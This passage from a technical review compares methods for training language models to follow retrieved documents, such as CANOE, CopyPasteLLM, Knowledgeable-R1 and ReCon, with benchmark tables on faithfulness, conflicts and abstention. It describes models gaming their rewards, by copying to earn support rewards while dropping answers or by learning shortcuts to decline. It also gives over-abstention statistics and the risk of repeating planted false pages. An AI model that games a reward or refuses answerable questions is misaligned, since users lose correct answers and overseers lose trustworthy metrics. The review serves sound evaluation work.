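CopyPasteLLM's lead on FaithEval is partly due to its training data, since 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues tested on the other 759 FaithEval questions, but the competing methods had not trained on questions of this kind. ConFiQA gives a fairer comparison with CANOE (though not with Context-DPO, which had trained on it), and CopyPasteLLM led CANOE there by 14 to 22 points. However, the models had to reply with a single letter, so CANOE's model could not reason first as it does in training. With true passages, CopyPasteLLM also raised average accuracy across the three models from 90.3% to 95.7%.

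Both the copying responses and the added answers contributed to these gains. When Long and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without the copying responses, it did worse on ConFiQA. When they kept those responses but left out the added answers, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. The added answers directly teach the model to choose what the document supports, much as CANOE's answer keys do.

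The trained model, CopyPasteLLM, also copied selectively. When it reasoned before answering, a typical response took 84% of its words from the context, compared with 55% for CANOE. CoCoLex, which favours copied words as the model writes, reached 99%, but only 17.9% of its FaithEval responses contained the expected answer, compared with 37.2% for CopyPasteLLM.

These results are compatible with those of Pham and colleagues. Long and colleagues measured which answer a model chose when the passage contradicted its memory, and copying from the passage seems to help with that choice. They did not measure whether the trained model's own sentences became more reliable.

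### When quotation is better

Quotation is the better choice when exact wording matters, as in a contract clause, a statute or a dosage instruction. It also helps readers who can't judge a paraphrase. Long and colleagues give the example of rare diseases, which many doctors know little about and patients often ask a model about without medical supervision. These readers can search the source for a quoted sentence to confirm that it is there.

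Pham and colleagues accept that some applications need quotation and suggest that an ordinary support reward already provides it. This seems too optimistic, because their plain-GRPO model copied heavily but left out many of the expected answers. A developer who wants quotations should also check that they answer the question. Even an exact quotation can mislead, as when the model quotes the two-month notice period but omits the next sentence, which exempts furnished flats.

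Quotation works less well when no single passage settles the question. Long and colleagues split medical research questions by whether experts had immediately agreed on the answer. CopyPasteLLM raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9% on questions where they had agreed. On the others, accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and for Llama-3.1-8B it fell slightly. Summaries, explanations for lay readers and comparisons of several documents also need sentences that don't appear in any source.

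Some answers need both quotation and inference. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cite the source sentences behind each sentence of its answer and to label each link as quotation, compression or inference. They found that models handle quotation well but struggle with inference. With these labels, a reader of a legal answer could trust the quoted clause and look more carefully at the conclusion drawn from it.

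A developer can also reward copying only from the relevant text. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) adds a bonus to the reward for a correct answer if the model's reasoning shares strings of words with the key evidence, and subtracts a penalty if it shares them with irrelevant passages. Without the penalty, a model could earn the bonus by copying everything. The method needs no checker, but someone has to label the evidence in advance.

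### Warning signs to plot during training

Shortcuts can appear early. In the plain-GRPO run, answers got shorter within the first quarter of training, and copying passed 70% by the halfway point. A developer should therefore test the model before training and regularly during it, using a fixed set of questions that includes some the documents can't answer. The limits of 3 points and 15% that Pham and colleagues use are somewhat arbitrary but are a reasonable starting point.

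- **The reward rises while accuracy falls.** A second checker may not reveal the problem. In the plain-GRPO run, a checker that played no part in training accepted 82.5% of the authored sentences before training and 96.1% afterwards, but few answers still contained any.
- **The copied share rises by more than 3 points.** The share of answers without a single authored sentence is also worth plotting, since it rose from 15% to 81% in that run. If the product is meant to quote, plot how often the quotations contain the expected answer instead.
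- **Answers become more than 15% shorter.** A fall in the number of supported authored sentences per answer shows that the model is leaving out content, and not just writing more concisely.
- **Refusals rise by more than 3 points on questions the documents answer.** Plot refusals on unanswerable questions separately, because there a fall is the warning sign.
- **Vacuous sentences rise by more than 3 points.** A list of the model's most frequent sentences is a cheap additional check, and would have exposed "A film was made."
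- **Sentences increasingly resemble earlier ones in the same answer.** Tan and colleagues correct their likelihood reward for length because a model could otherwise inflate it with repeated text from the documents.
- **Answers grow longer without containing more of the expected answers.** The model may be adding supported sentences that nobody asked for, which neither a checker nor a copy test will catch.

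## Documents that are insufficient, contradictory or wrong

Every passage in CANOE's training set contains the answer to its question, so a model trained on it never practises declining to answer. In practice, a lease may not say whether pets are allowed, two search results may give different dates for the same event, and a web page may be false. Each case calls for different behaviour, and training that improves behaviour in one case can worsen it in another.

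### When the document lacks the answer

If a tenant asks whether the lease allows a dog, and the lease doesn't mention animals, the model should reply that the lease doesn't cover the question. It may add what landlords usually accept, as long as it makes clear that this isn't from the lease. Answering only "No" would present a guess as a term of the lease.

A test of this behaviour needs to use the same question with and without the evidence. Otherwise, a model could do well just by declining the kind of question that tends to be unanswerable. PFaithBench, the benchmark in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, contains 3,344 pairs of passages, with one question per pair. One question is about the year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient passage dates compulsory education in Massachusetts to 1852, and the insufficient passage is the same except that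 it omits the state and the year. For questions that need several facts, the researchers replaced one of the supporting passages with an irrelevant one.

The prompt instructs the model to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if the passage is not enough. A language model then labels each reply as right, wrong or declined, and the researchers compute five measures from the labels:

- Over-answering is the share of insufficient passages for which the model gives any answer.
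- Over-abstention is the share of sufficient passages for which it declines.
- Leakage is the share of insufficient passages for which it gives the reference answer anyway, presumably from memory.
- Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which it answers with the sufficient passage and declines with the insufficient one.
- Strict accuracy also requires the answer to be right.

The researchers tested 27 open models, 12 of them both with and without written reasoning, which gives 39 sets of results. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, over-answering was more common than over-abstention in 34 of the 39. These are some of the averages:

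| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Decision accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.7% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 33.8% | 8.1% | 59.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 56.4% | 4.0% | 40.9% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 74.7% | 64.4% |

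Olmo-3-7B declined 87.8% of the unanswerable questions, so a test made up only of those would have ranked it first. But it also declined almost half the answerable questions, so its strict accuracy is slightly below that of Llama-3.1-8B, which declines too rarely.

Reasoning increased over-answering in 10 of the 12 models tested with and without it. For Qwen3-32B, it raised the share of right answers on sufficient passages only from 78.2% to 79.6%, while the share of insufficient passages on which the model correctly declined fell from 66.2% to 43.6%. The researchers suspect the cause is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which often treats a justified refusal as a wrong answer, so that guessing can only help. Reasoning itself may not be the problem, though, since Qwen3.5-9B over-answered much less with reasoning (17.3%) than without it (32.1%).

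Measured leakage explains some of the over-answering, but less than half of it in every model family. The measure misses some cases. One false passage gives Catalan as the native language of the singer Camila Cabello, who was born in Havana. Llama-3.3-70B answered "Catalan" from that passage and "Spanish" once that sentence was removed. It had clearly fallen back on what it knew, but the reference answer is "Catalan", so "Spanish" counts as an ordinary error. Measured leakage on the false passages is therefore close to zero because of how the measure is defined. The measure also counts some lucky guesses as memory, such as when a question has only two possible answers.

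### Training a model to decline

The same researchers used GRPO to train four Llama and Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on questions from the same sources as PFaithBench. When a passage was insufficient, the model earned 1 point for declining to answer and lost 1 for giving any answer. When a passage was sufficient, the model earned 1 point for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for declining.

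They first varied where the two kinds of passage came from. In one version, all the answerable items needed several facts and all the unanswerable ones needed a single fact. Another version reversed this, and a third gave each question both a sufficient and an insufficient passage. The results for Llama-3.1-8B differ enormously:

| Training data | Over-answering, several facts | Over-abstention, several facts | Over-answering, single fact | Over-abstention, single fact |
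|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Answerable: several facts. Unanswerable: single fact | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Answerable: single fact. Unanswerable: several facts | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both passages for each question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

In the mismatched versions, the type of question predicted whether declining would earn the reward, so the model did not need to look for the evidence, and it seems to have learned this shortcut. Taking answerable questions from one dataset and unanswerable ones from another is convenient but risks the same result. With matched passages, strict accuracy rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on questions that need several facts, and from 45.1% to 76.0% on the true passages from ConFiQA, which the training data did not include.

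The proportion of answerable items mattered just as much. The figures below average the four parts of the benchmark, again for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Share of answerable items in training | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

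After training on answerable items alone, the model answered almost every question, whatever the passage contained. CANOE's data also contains only answerable items. Its reward differs somewhat, since a wrong answer earns no more than a refusal, but the researchers tested a similar rule that deducted 1 point for either a wrong answer or a refusal. After training under that rule with only answerable items, Llama-3.1-8B still answered 96.6% of the questions on true ConFiQA passages with the evidence removed. Qwen3-4B answered 39.6%, up from 28.2% before training. The damage varies between models, so anyone who uses CANOE's recipe should measure it.

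Deducting the same amount for wrong answers and refusals also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's strict accuracy on the true ConFiQA passages. With 25% answerable items, it was 1.4%, compared with 67.0% under the original rule. One likely reason is that when a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, all its rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from it under GRPO. Under the original rule, wrong answers score higher than refusals, so the model still learns to attempt an answer when the passage is sufficient.

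An even mix of matched pairs is therefore a sensible starting point, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. The trained Llama model still declined to answer about one in seven answerable questions.

### When passages contradict each other

If two search results disagree, the model should usually report both answers and where each comes from. It should choose between them only if something in the passages settles the matter, such as a later date or a correction. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six types of conflict: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. In several of these, both passages can be true, so a model that chooses one discards a true statement. For example, a city's population in 2010 differs from its population in 2020, "born in France" is compatible with "born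 in Lyon", and two critics can disagree about a film.

Yang and colleagues tested seven models on 5,781 examples and found a consistent bias towards evidence earlier in the prompt. A developer can easily check for this by reversing the order of the passages and seeing whether the answer changes.

Most training methods nevertheless aim at a single answer. *Disentangling Reasoning Logic to Resolve Explicit Knowledge Conflicts*, by Zheng, Huang and colleagues, presents Knowledge Conflict Reasoning (KCR), which is meant to stop models from mixing incompatible accounts. Suppose one article reports that a museum opened in 1998 under a director named Dupont, and another that it opened in 2003 under Martin. A model might answer "in 1998, under Martin", which neither article supports. KCR separates the conflicting passages into distinct lines of reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning to reward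 the model for following one coherent line to its conclusion.

In the version that Ma and colleagues retrained, the reward gives a weight of 2 each to coherent reasoning and a correct answer, and a weight of 1 each to format and to consistency between the reasoning and the answer. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, encodes the model's reasoning and a reference chain from the reliable passage. Someone has to label the reliable passage for training, but nobody supplies that label when the model is in use, so it can rely only on cues it learned to associate with reliable passages.

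### Balancing two kinds of conflict

The same system can encounter passages that contradict each other and passages that contradict the model's memory. Ma and colleagues found that training on a mixture of both kinds of conflict tends to favour whichever kind produces the larger advantages. Their method, ReCon, corrects for this during training.

They built the items from ConflictBank, which supplies true and false documents for each question. Because a conflict with memory depends on what the model remembers, they first asked each model the question without documents:

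| Kind of conflict | If the model knew the answer | If the model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Between documents | One true document, one to three false | One true document, one to three false |
| With memory | One to three false documents | One true document |

ReCon always rewards the true answer. So when every document is false but the model can answer correctly from memory, ReCon rewards it for contradicting the documents, whereas CANOE rewards it for following them.

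At each step, ReCon calculates the average absolute advantage for each of the two kinds of conflict. If one of five rollouts for a question is right, it has an advantage of +2 and the others have −0.5, so the average is 0.8. If all five are wrong, the average is 0. A kind of conflict for which the model often gets every rollout wrong therefore has little influence on the update. When the two averages differ by more than 0.005, which happened in about 90% of the steps, ReCon gives the model extra practice on the kind with the smaller average.

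ReCon takes a recent question on which every rollout failed and picks one of those rollouts, preferring those that were uncertain and close to the right answer. It finds a point in the reasoning where the model's uncertainty suddenly rose and samples new continuations from there, because sampling more answers from the beginning would mostly produce more failures.

Ma and colleagues retrained the competing methods on the same data. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, measured by F1, which scores the word overlap between the model's answer and the true one. RAMDocs is a second collection of conflicting documents that none of the methods were trained on.

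| Method | ConflictBank: between documents | ConflictBank: with memory | ConflictBank: all | RAMDocs: between documents | RAMDocs: with memory | RAMDocs: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 78.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 | 57.2 | 49.2 | 53.3 |
| Trustworthy Alignment | 77.8 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 44.1 | 47.6 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 56.6 | 52.3 | 54.3 |
| KCR | 82.2 | 74.6 | 79.3 | 59.4 | 46.1 | 52.3 |
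| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |

KCR and Knowledgeable-R1 (a method for resisting false documents) each did well on the kind of conflict it was designed for, but improved little or got worse on the other. ReCon roughly matched KCR on conflicts between documents and beat every other method on conflicts between documents and the model's memory. Extra computation doesn't explain this result, because ReCon still scored 82.4 overall, compared with 79.3 for KCR, when every method was limited to at most eight rollouts per question. When Ma and colleagues kept the branching but ignored the kind of conflict, the overall score fell to 77.8.

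A model trained on the two kinds in sequence ended up worse at whichever kind came first than a model trained on the mixture with plain GRPO, so developers should mix the two.

These items may allow a shortcut. A conflict between documents always involves one true document and at least one false one, so the true document is never in the majority. If the false documents agree with one another, a model could learn to prefer the document that disagrees with the rest, which would work poorly in a system where most sources are sound. Good results on RAMDocs make this less likely but don't rule it out. The scores also measure only the final answer, so a model that chose the right side without mentioning the dispute would score as well as one that explained it.

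### The objection that faithfulness training teaches gullibility

In May 2024, Google's search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that both answers were faithful to the pages the system had retrieved. The system's mistake was to treat those pages, a forum joke and a satirical article, as reliable.

Half of CANOE's items contain a false passage and reward the false answer. Trustworthy Alignment, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also penalizes the true answer. A model trained in either way might repeat any falsehood that someone plants in a web page, and the better it follows documents, the more useful it is to that person.

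CANOE's items give a model little practice in telling a request for a document's content from a request for the truth. For example, the question below a false passage about France's capital is just "What is the capital of France?" The model could therefore learn to repeat a document's errors when the user wants the truth, even though reporting a claim doesn't require believing it, as when a historian describes the contents of a forged letter. A developer could reduce this risk by adding items that warn that the passage may contain errors and ask for the truth, with "Paris" as the answer.

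### Rewarding the use of memory

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, which trains a model to resist false documents. Ordinary GRPO can fail at this because a model with a convincing false passage in its prompt may never sample the answer it remembers, so that answer is never reinforced.

They solve this by sampling some answers without the passage. Suppose the passage names Lyon as the capital of France, and the rewarded answer is "Paris". Without the passage, the model answers "Paris" three times and "Marseille" once. With the passage, it answers "Lyon" all four times. Ordinary GRPO would compare only the four "Lyon" answers, which all earn 0, so the model would learn nothing from them.

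Knowledgeable-R1 compares all eight rewards. Their mean is 3/8 and their standard deviation is 0.48, so each "Paris" has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.48, or about +1.3, and each "Lyon" about −0.8. The update then makes the three "Paris" answers more probable *when the false passage is present*, although the model wrote them without it. Knowledgeable-R1 also compares the answers sampled without the passage with each other, which keeps the model's memory accurate, and separately compares those sampled with the passage, which rewards good use of it.

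Retrieved documents are usually helpful, so on most training questions, answers from memory will score lower than answers from the documents. To keep the model from learning to ignore its memory entirely, the method multiplies the negative advantages of answers from memory by a factor between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on the part of ConFiQA in which every fact in the chain is false, and counted the true answer as correct:

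| Method | True answers |
|---|---|
| Prompting with the false passage | 8.1% |
| Prompting without any passage | 25.8% |
| GRPO with the passage | 19.7% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 37.3% |

With the false passage, the model lost more than two thirds of the correct answers it could give on its own. Training with Knowledgeable-R1 more than made up for this, though the model still got most questions wrong. Lin and colleagues report no loss from the method when the documents are accurate. But in Ma and colleagues' comparison, it scored 3.6 points lower than plain GRPO when true and false documents appeared together.

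Si and colleagues also use ConFiQA, but count the false answer as correct. On the question about Bobby Moore's head of state, CANOE rewards "Željko Komšić", while Knowledgeable-R1 rewards "Charles III". No model can improve on both scores unless the prompts differ, so a developer has to decide which behaviour the product needs before choosing a method.

### Making trust in the documents explicit

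Suppose a system's documents are right with probability 0.8 and the model's memory with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent. The two sources disagree, and exactly one is right. The chance that the document is right and memory wrong is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. So the document is the right one with probability

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.73.

The model should go with the document here, but small changes in the assumptions alter the answer:

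| Document right | Memory right | Probability that the document is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.22 |

The second row might describe a well-known fact such as the capital of France, and the third might describe an obscure one. In the last row, most of the documents are bad. If both sources can be wrong in different ways, the first figure drops from 0.73 to 0.62. Independence between the sources is also a strong assumption, because a model may have learned the same error from the same website.

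Pham and Tran build their argument on this kind of calculation. They give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Let π be the share of documents that are right. Any fixed rule, such as "follow the document", then has the expected score

S(π) = π·S(1) + (1 − π)·S(0),

which is a straight line between its score when all documents are right and its score when all are wrong. With a memory that is right 60% of the time, always following the document scores 2π − 1 and always answering from memory scores 0.2. Following the document is better if π is above 0.6, and worse below it. A system that knows π can switch rules at that point, and so does at least as well as either rule everywhere. By this argument, rewarding obedience to false passages is not wrong in itself. It commits the model to one line, which is the best one only where the documents are reliable.

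Measuring how strongly a system's sources disagree can show that something is wrong, but not which source is wrong. As a model writes, the AdaCAD method gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran tested AdaCAD on GRACE, a set of questions based on Wikidata facts that is unrelated to the reasoning-step benchmark of the same name. They kept each question fixed and made the supplied facts right, incomplete, wrong or contradictory. When the facts were wrong, AdaCAD's average weight was nearly the same whether Llama-3.1-8B had learned the right answer (0.375) or hadn't (0.367).

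Their own system leaves the language model unchanged. The model states what it knows in the form of short notes, once with its most probable wording and five more times with random sampling. A small trained network estimates how reliable each note is, partly from how often the model repeated it. The model then writes down both what the context supports and what it knows, and a classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The operator supplies π, and the system adjusts the candidates that come from the context:

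logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25,

where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)), and 0.25 is the share of fully correct contexts in the classifier's training data. An answer with a probability of 30% under that assumption rises to 84% if the operator sets π to 0.8. The system gives the most probable answer if its adjusted probability exceeds 50%, and otherwise declines.

With Qwen3.5-35B, the system scored 45.3 on a scale from −100 (every answer wrong) to 100 (every answer right). The best competing method scored 29.4, and simply prompting the model with the facts scored 22.6. Most of the gain came from wrong contexts, where the score rose from −63.9 to 17.9. The gain depended on writing the notes. When the context was wrong, Qwen correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it could answer unaided, even though the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. With the notes, it correctly answered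 67.0% of them.

The results were weaker on other tests. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain errors, the Llama version scored −29.1. This was well ahead of most other methods, but a method that ignores the document and often declines to answer scored −9.5. The classifier was badly overconfident on this unfamiliar text, assigning an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On legal questions about housing, where the model's own answers were mostly wrong, the Qwen version did worse than plain prompting.

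An operator also has to estimate π, perhaps by checking a sample of retrieved documents by hand. A single value for a whole collection is crude, because an official register deserves more trust than a forum. It would also be misleading if an attacker planted false pages about one subject. The method could be extended to use a separate value for each type of source.

This approach could be combined with faithfulness training. CANOE trains a model to give an accurate account of what the document contains, which the system needs. Another component, which an operator can inspect and adjust, then determines whether to rely on the document.

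### Telling the user about the conflict

A model can also report the passage's claim, warn that it conflicts with what the model learned in training, and let the reader decide between them. When the model has no good estimate of either source's reliability, this warning is more useful than silently choosing one.

*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) divides the task into noticing a conflict, locating the conflicting information, and giving a distinct answer for each side. The models of the time were good at the first but struggled with the other two. Special instructions helped them notice conflicts and give separate answers, but locating the conflicting information remained difficult. In the Cabello example, Llama-3.3-70B located the conflict in its reasoning, noting that Catalan was an unlikely native language for someone born in Havana.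 But it answered only "Catalan", so a user who saw only the answer would have had no warning.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TCR, a system that measures signs of a conflict with three numbers: how closely the passage matches the subject of the question, how factually consistent the two are, and how well the model could answer unaided. TCR passes these numbers to the language model through a short sequence of trained values at the start of the prompt. The model replaced its own answer with the passage's in about 42% of cases when its estimated ability to answer unaided was below 0.3, and in 4% when it was above 0.7.

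TCR's conflict scores agreed fairly well with human judgements, with a correlation of 0.69. TCR only uses the scores to steer the answer, but an application could also show them to users as a warning. TCR's effect on false passages is unclear. Ye and colleagues report that it reduced the rate at which misleading passages override the model by 29.3 points. But in their results table, where lower is marked as better, the rate rises from 19.5 to 61.9 for Llama-3-8B on one question set. Perhaps the table's label is reversed, but the figures as published don't support the claim. When Pham and Tran ran TCR on their own questions, it scored 17.0, compared with 27.5 for the same Llama model with ordinary prompting.

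A developer could use CANOE's existing items to train a model to report conflicts, because each false passage comes with both the false answer and the true one. The reward could require both answers, each attributed to its source, and deduct points for warnings about true passages. Without that deduction, the model could learn to attach a warning to everything. Zhang and colleagues rewarded either answer and found that models rarely mention both unprompted, so training would probably have to start with some supervised examples.

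### Whether training makes models easier to mislead

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether faithfulness training makes models easier to mislead, but several results come close.

In Ma and colleagues' comparison, Trustworthy Alignment scored 0.9 to 5.2 points lower than plain GRPO on conflicts with memory, across all three models and both collections. This is consistent with the objection, but the two methods also use different algorithms. The conflicts include both items where the document is false and items where it is true and memory is wrong, and Ma and colleagues don't report these separately. A model that had come to follow documents more readily would lose points on the false documents and might gain them on the true ones.

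*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* suggests that training can make a model more likely to repeat false claims from a passage, even if no training passage was deliberately falsified. After training on matched pairs, Llama-3.1-8B gave the false answer from ConFiQA's altered passages in 47.0% of cases, up from 29.6%. Its accuracy on the true versions barely changed, from 84.5% to 85.8%, so better reading is unlikely to explain the increase. The prompt told the model to use only the passage, so giving the false answer was the intended behaviour. It is unknown whether the model would still do this when a user asks for the truth.

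The clearest harm comes from methods that alter the model's predictions as it writes. Pham and Tran looked at 267 cases in which Llama knew the answer but the supplied facts were wrong. Llama answered wrongly in 19.9% of them with ordinary prompting, 47.9% with CAD, which strengthens the influence of the context by a fixed amount, and 69.7% with AdaCAD. When the supplied facts were right, AdaCAD scored highest. Training might also improve answers when the facts are right and worsen them when the facts are wrong, but it changes the model in a different way, and a trained model could learn to respond to the wording of the request.

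The missing experiment would be easy to run. A tester could write plausible false passages about facts that both CANOE's model and the original model know, then ask each model what the passage states and what is true. If CANOE's model did better than the original on the first question and equally well on the second, the objection would be much weaker. Testing the models without documents, as Si and colleagues do, can show only whether they still know the facts, not whether they would use that knowledge when a passage contradicts it.

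## Comparing the trained models with the alternatives

Si and colleagues tested CANOE on eleven datasets. They compared the CANOE-trained Llama-3-8B with the original model and with versions trained by fine-tuning on CANOE's 10,000 items, by Context-DPO, and by SCOPE, a method from Duong and colleagues that makes generated text more faithful. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is exact match and the second is containment. The XSum news summaries are scored with FaithScore.

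| Test | Original | SFT | Context-DPO | SCOPE | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (false passages) | 49.2 / 58.2 | 65.1 / 70.3 | 66.3 / 72.9 | 35.7 / 64.6 | 73.5 / 80.9 |
| FiQA (same questions, true passages) | 11.4 / 59.3 | 35.9 / 59.9 | 40.9 / 59.5 | 7.1 / 68.7 | 82.7 / 84.9 |
| Name-swapped Natural Questions | 37.8 / 45.2 | 52.6 / 65.7 | 54.6 / 62.3 | 33.8 / 60.6 | 66.7 / 73.4 |
| FaithEval | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 55.7 | 74.6 |
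| FollowRAG (ordinary retrieval) | 31.1 / 44.8 | 19.2 / 21.0 | 29.9 / 43.8 | 30.1 / 46.2 | 40.9 / 51.7 |
| XSum | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| Overall average | 47.7 / 57.4 | 50.9 / 56.4 | 54.0 / 59.8 | 46.6 / 63.3 | 70.3 / 73.6 |

FollowRAG combines four question sets with retrieved passages, some of which lack the answer, and counts as one test in the average. The average also includes a text simplification task, where CANOE raised FaithScore by 7.3 points, and a set of questions with long answers, where it raised FaithScore by 6.4 points.

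CANOE scored highest on every test. Fine-tuning on the same items improved results on false passages but more than halved the containment score on FollowRAG. The drop was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B (from 45.3 to 41.7), but its overall average still fell. So the items alone don't explain CANOE's results.

Si and colleagues asked the FaithEval questions without any passages to check whether training had erased facts. The trained models did about as well as the originals. They also ran three Chinese tests from LongBench, a set of long-input tasks, with GPT-4o judging the answers. Llama's score rose from 80.1 to 88.2 on questions about one document, from 65.2 to 75.3 on questions about several, and from 42.2 to 65.2 on meeting summaries. The improvement seems to carry over to another language and to texts longer than CANOE's training inputs, which were at most 1,024 tokens.

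Three doctoral students then compared the original and trained Llama models on 90 long answers, judging readability, faithfulness, helpfulness and naturalness. They favoured the model trained with CANOE, but with so few answers, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. When the students had no majority, they discussed the case and voted again, so their judgements weren't fully independent.

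Si and colleagues also report that CANOE makes models less confident in their false statements. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own text. But they selected the ten unfaithful replies with the highest perplexity from each dataset, so the result is weak evidence about typical errors.

### What else could explain the gains

FiQA alone accounts for 8.9 of the 22.6 points that CANOE added to the exact-match average. Much of the gain on FiQA came from shorter replies, since containment rose far less. The answer keys or the scoring may also differ between FiQA and ConFiQA. The two ask the same questions, yet the original model's exact-match score was 11.4% on FiQA, where the passages are true, and 49.2% on ConFiQA, where they are false. A model has no obvious reason to be wordier when the passage is true. Extracting a short answer from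 every model's reply in the same way, then scoring it against the same list of accepted names, would settle this. Until then, the 16.2-point gain in average containment is the safer figure.

Si and colleagues tested CANOE with its training prompt, which asks for reasoning, a long answer and a short answer. For short-answer questions, they gave the other models a plain prompt that asked for "just a few words". The comparison lacks a control in which the original Llama receives CANOE's prompt. Ideally, it would also include CANOE with the plain prompt.

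CANOE's training has an effect even without the reasoning prompt, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the conditions. When Long and colleagues compared the models without letting any of them reason first, CANOE still beat a context-only prompt by 13 to 27 points on ConFiQA. On FaithEval it led by only 4.3 points, compared with a gain of 22.6 points in Si and colleagues' own test.

CANOE's training items share their relations and popular subjects with ConFiQA, so the model may have practised on facts that appear in the test. This overlap probably isn't the main cause of the gains, because containment rose more on name-swapped Natural Questions, which have a different origin, than on ConFiQA (28.2 points versus 22.6). Retraining without any of ConFiQA's entities and relations would show how much the overlap matters.

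On FollowRAG, which tests ordinary retrieval, CANOE raised containment by only 6.9 points, with gains on the four question sets ranging from 5.1 points on HotpotQA to 8.9 on WebQSP. Faithfulness to the retrieved passages can't produce an answer they lack, so a tester should score questions whose passages contain the answer separately from those whose passages don't. If CANOE's gain were still small when the passages contain the answer, its training would be of limited use for ordinary searches.

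The figure also depends on which of CANOE's two answers is scored. Its long answers contained the expected answer 61.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for its short ones. Si and colleagues recommend showing users the long answers, but for a fair comparison, the original model would also need to write long answers.

**Old competitors.** CANOE's Llama model has a higher average than GPT-4o and o1, but the versions tested date from August and December 2024. Its lead also comes entirely from the tests with false passages. These are the containment scores, with FaithEval accuracy and FaithScore where containment doesn't apply:

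| Model | Three tests with false passages | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 75.3 |
| o1 | 49.7 | 76.8 |
| CANOE, Llama-3-8B | 76.3 | 72.1 |
| CANOE, Qwen2.5-14B | 79.7 | 75.7 |

On the other five tests, the smaller CANOE model scored lower than both GPT-4o and o1. Those two models may also have recognized false claims in the passages and given the true answer instead, since the short-answer prompt instructed them to "refer to the passages" but not to accept errors in them. A fair rerun would use current models and explicitly ask what the passage states.

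### How CANOE fared in later comparisons

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares CANOE with a new method, ProbeRAG, on two newer models. ProbeRAG first has GPT-4o split the context into single statements and discards those least relevant to the question. A small classifier then uses the model's internal activations to find statements that contradict the model's memory. Finally, ProbeRAG fine-tunes the model to attend more to these statements.

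These are exact-match scores for Llama-3.1-8B. KRE is a prompting method, while context-aware decoding and AdaCAD change how the model chooses its words.

| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, every step false | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.1 | 49.0 | 22.5 | 46.0 |
| KRE | 12.1 | 74.7 | 59.8 | 43.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 42.7 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 41.8 |
| AdaCAD | 47.7 | 48.1 | 32.5 | 51.2 |
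| Context-DPO | 53.7 | 76.7 | 67.7 | 45.8 |
| CANOE | 56.3 | 77.7 | 74.2 | 49.7 |
| ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 53.3 |

CANOE came second to ProbeRAG on ConFiQA and FaithEval, though it raised the FaithEval score by only 3.2 points. On SQuAD, where the passages are true, AdaCAD, which needs no training, beat it. With Qwen3-8B, CANOE again came second on the false passages. Its exact-match score on FaithEval rose by 36.4 points, but its F1 score, which gives credit for overlapping words, rose by only 14.8. This again suggests that the answer format changed.

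The comparison is limited because a rival method's score in someone else's paper is weak evidence of what the method can do. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* describes CANOE, which uses GRPO, as a DPO method, so its rerun may not have followed the original recipe closely. Context-DPO also had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B in that paper, unlike in other studies. Its results on FaithEval vary even more between papers. It lowered Llama's score from 52.0 to 37.5 in Si and colleagues' test and changed it by less than a point in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, while Long and colleagues found it 13 points better than a context-only prompt.

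### Training on pairs of answers

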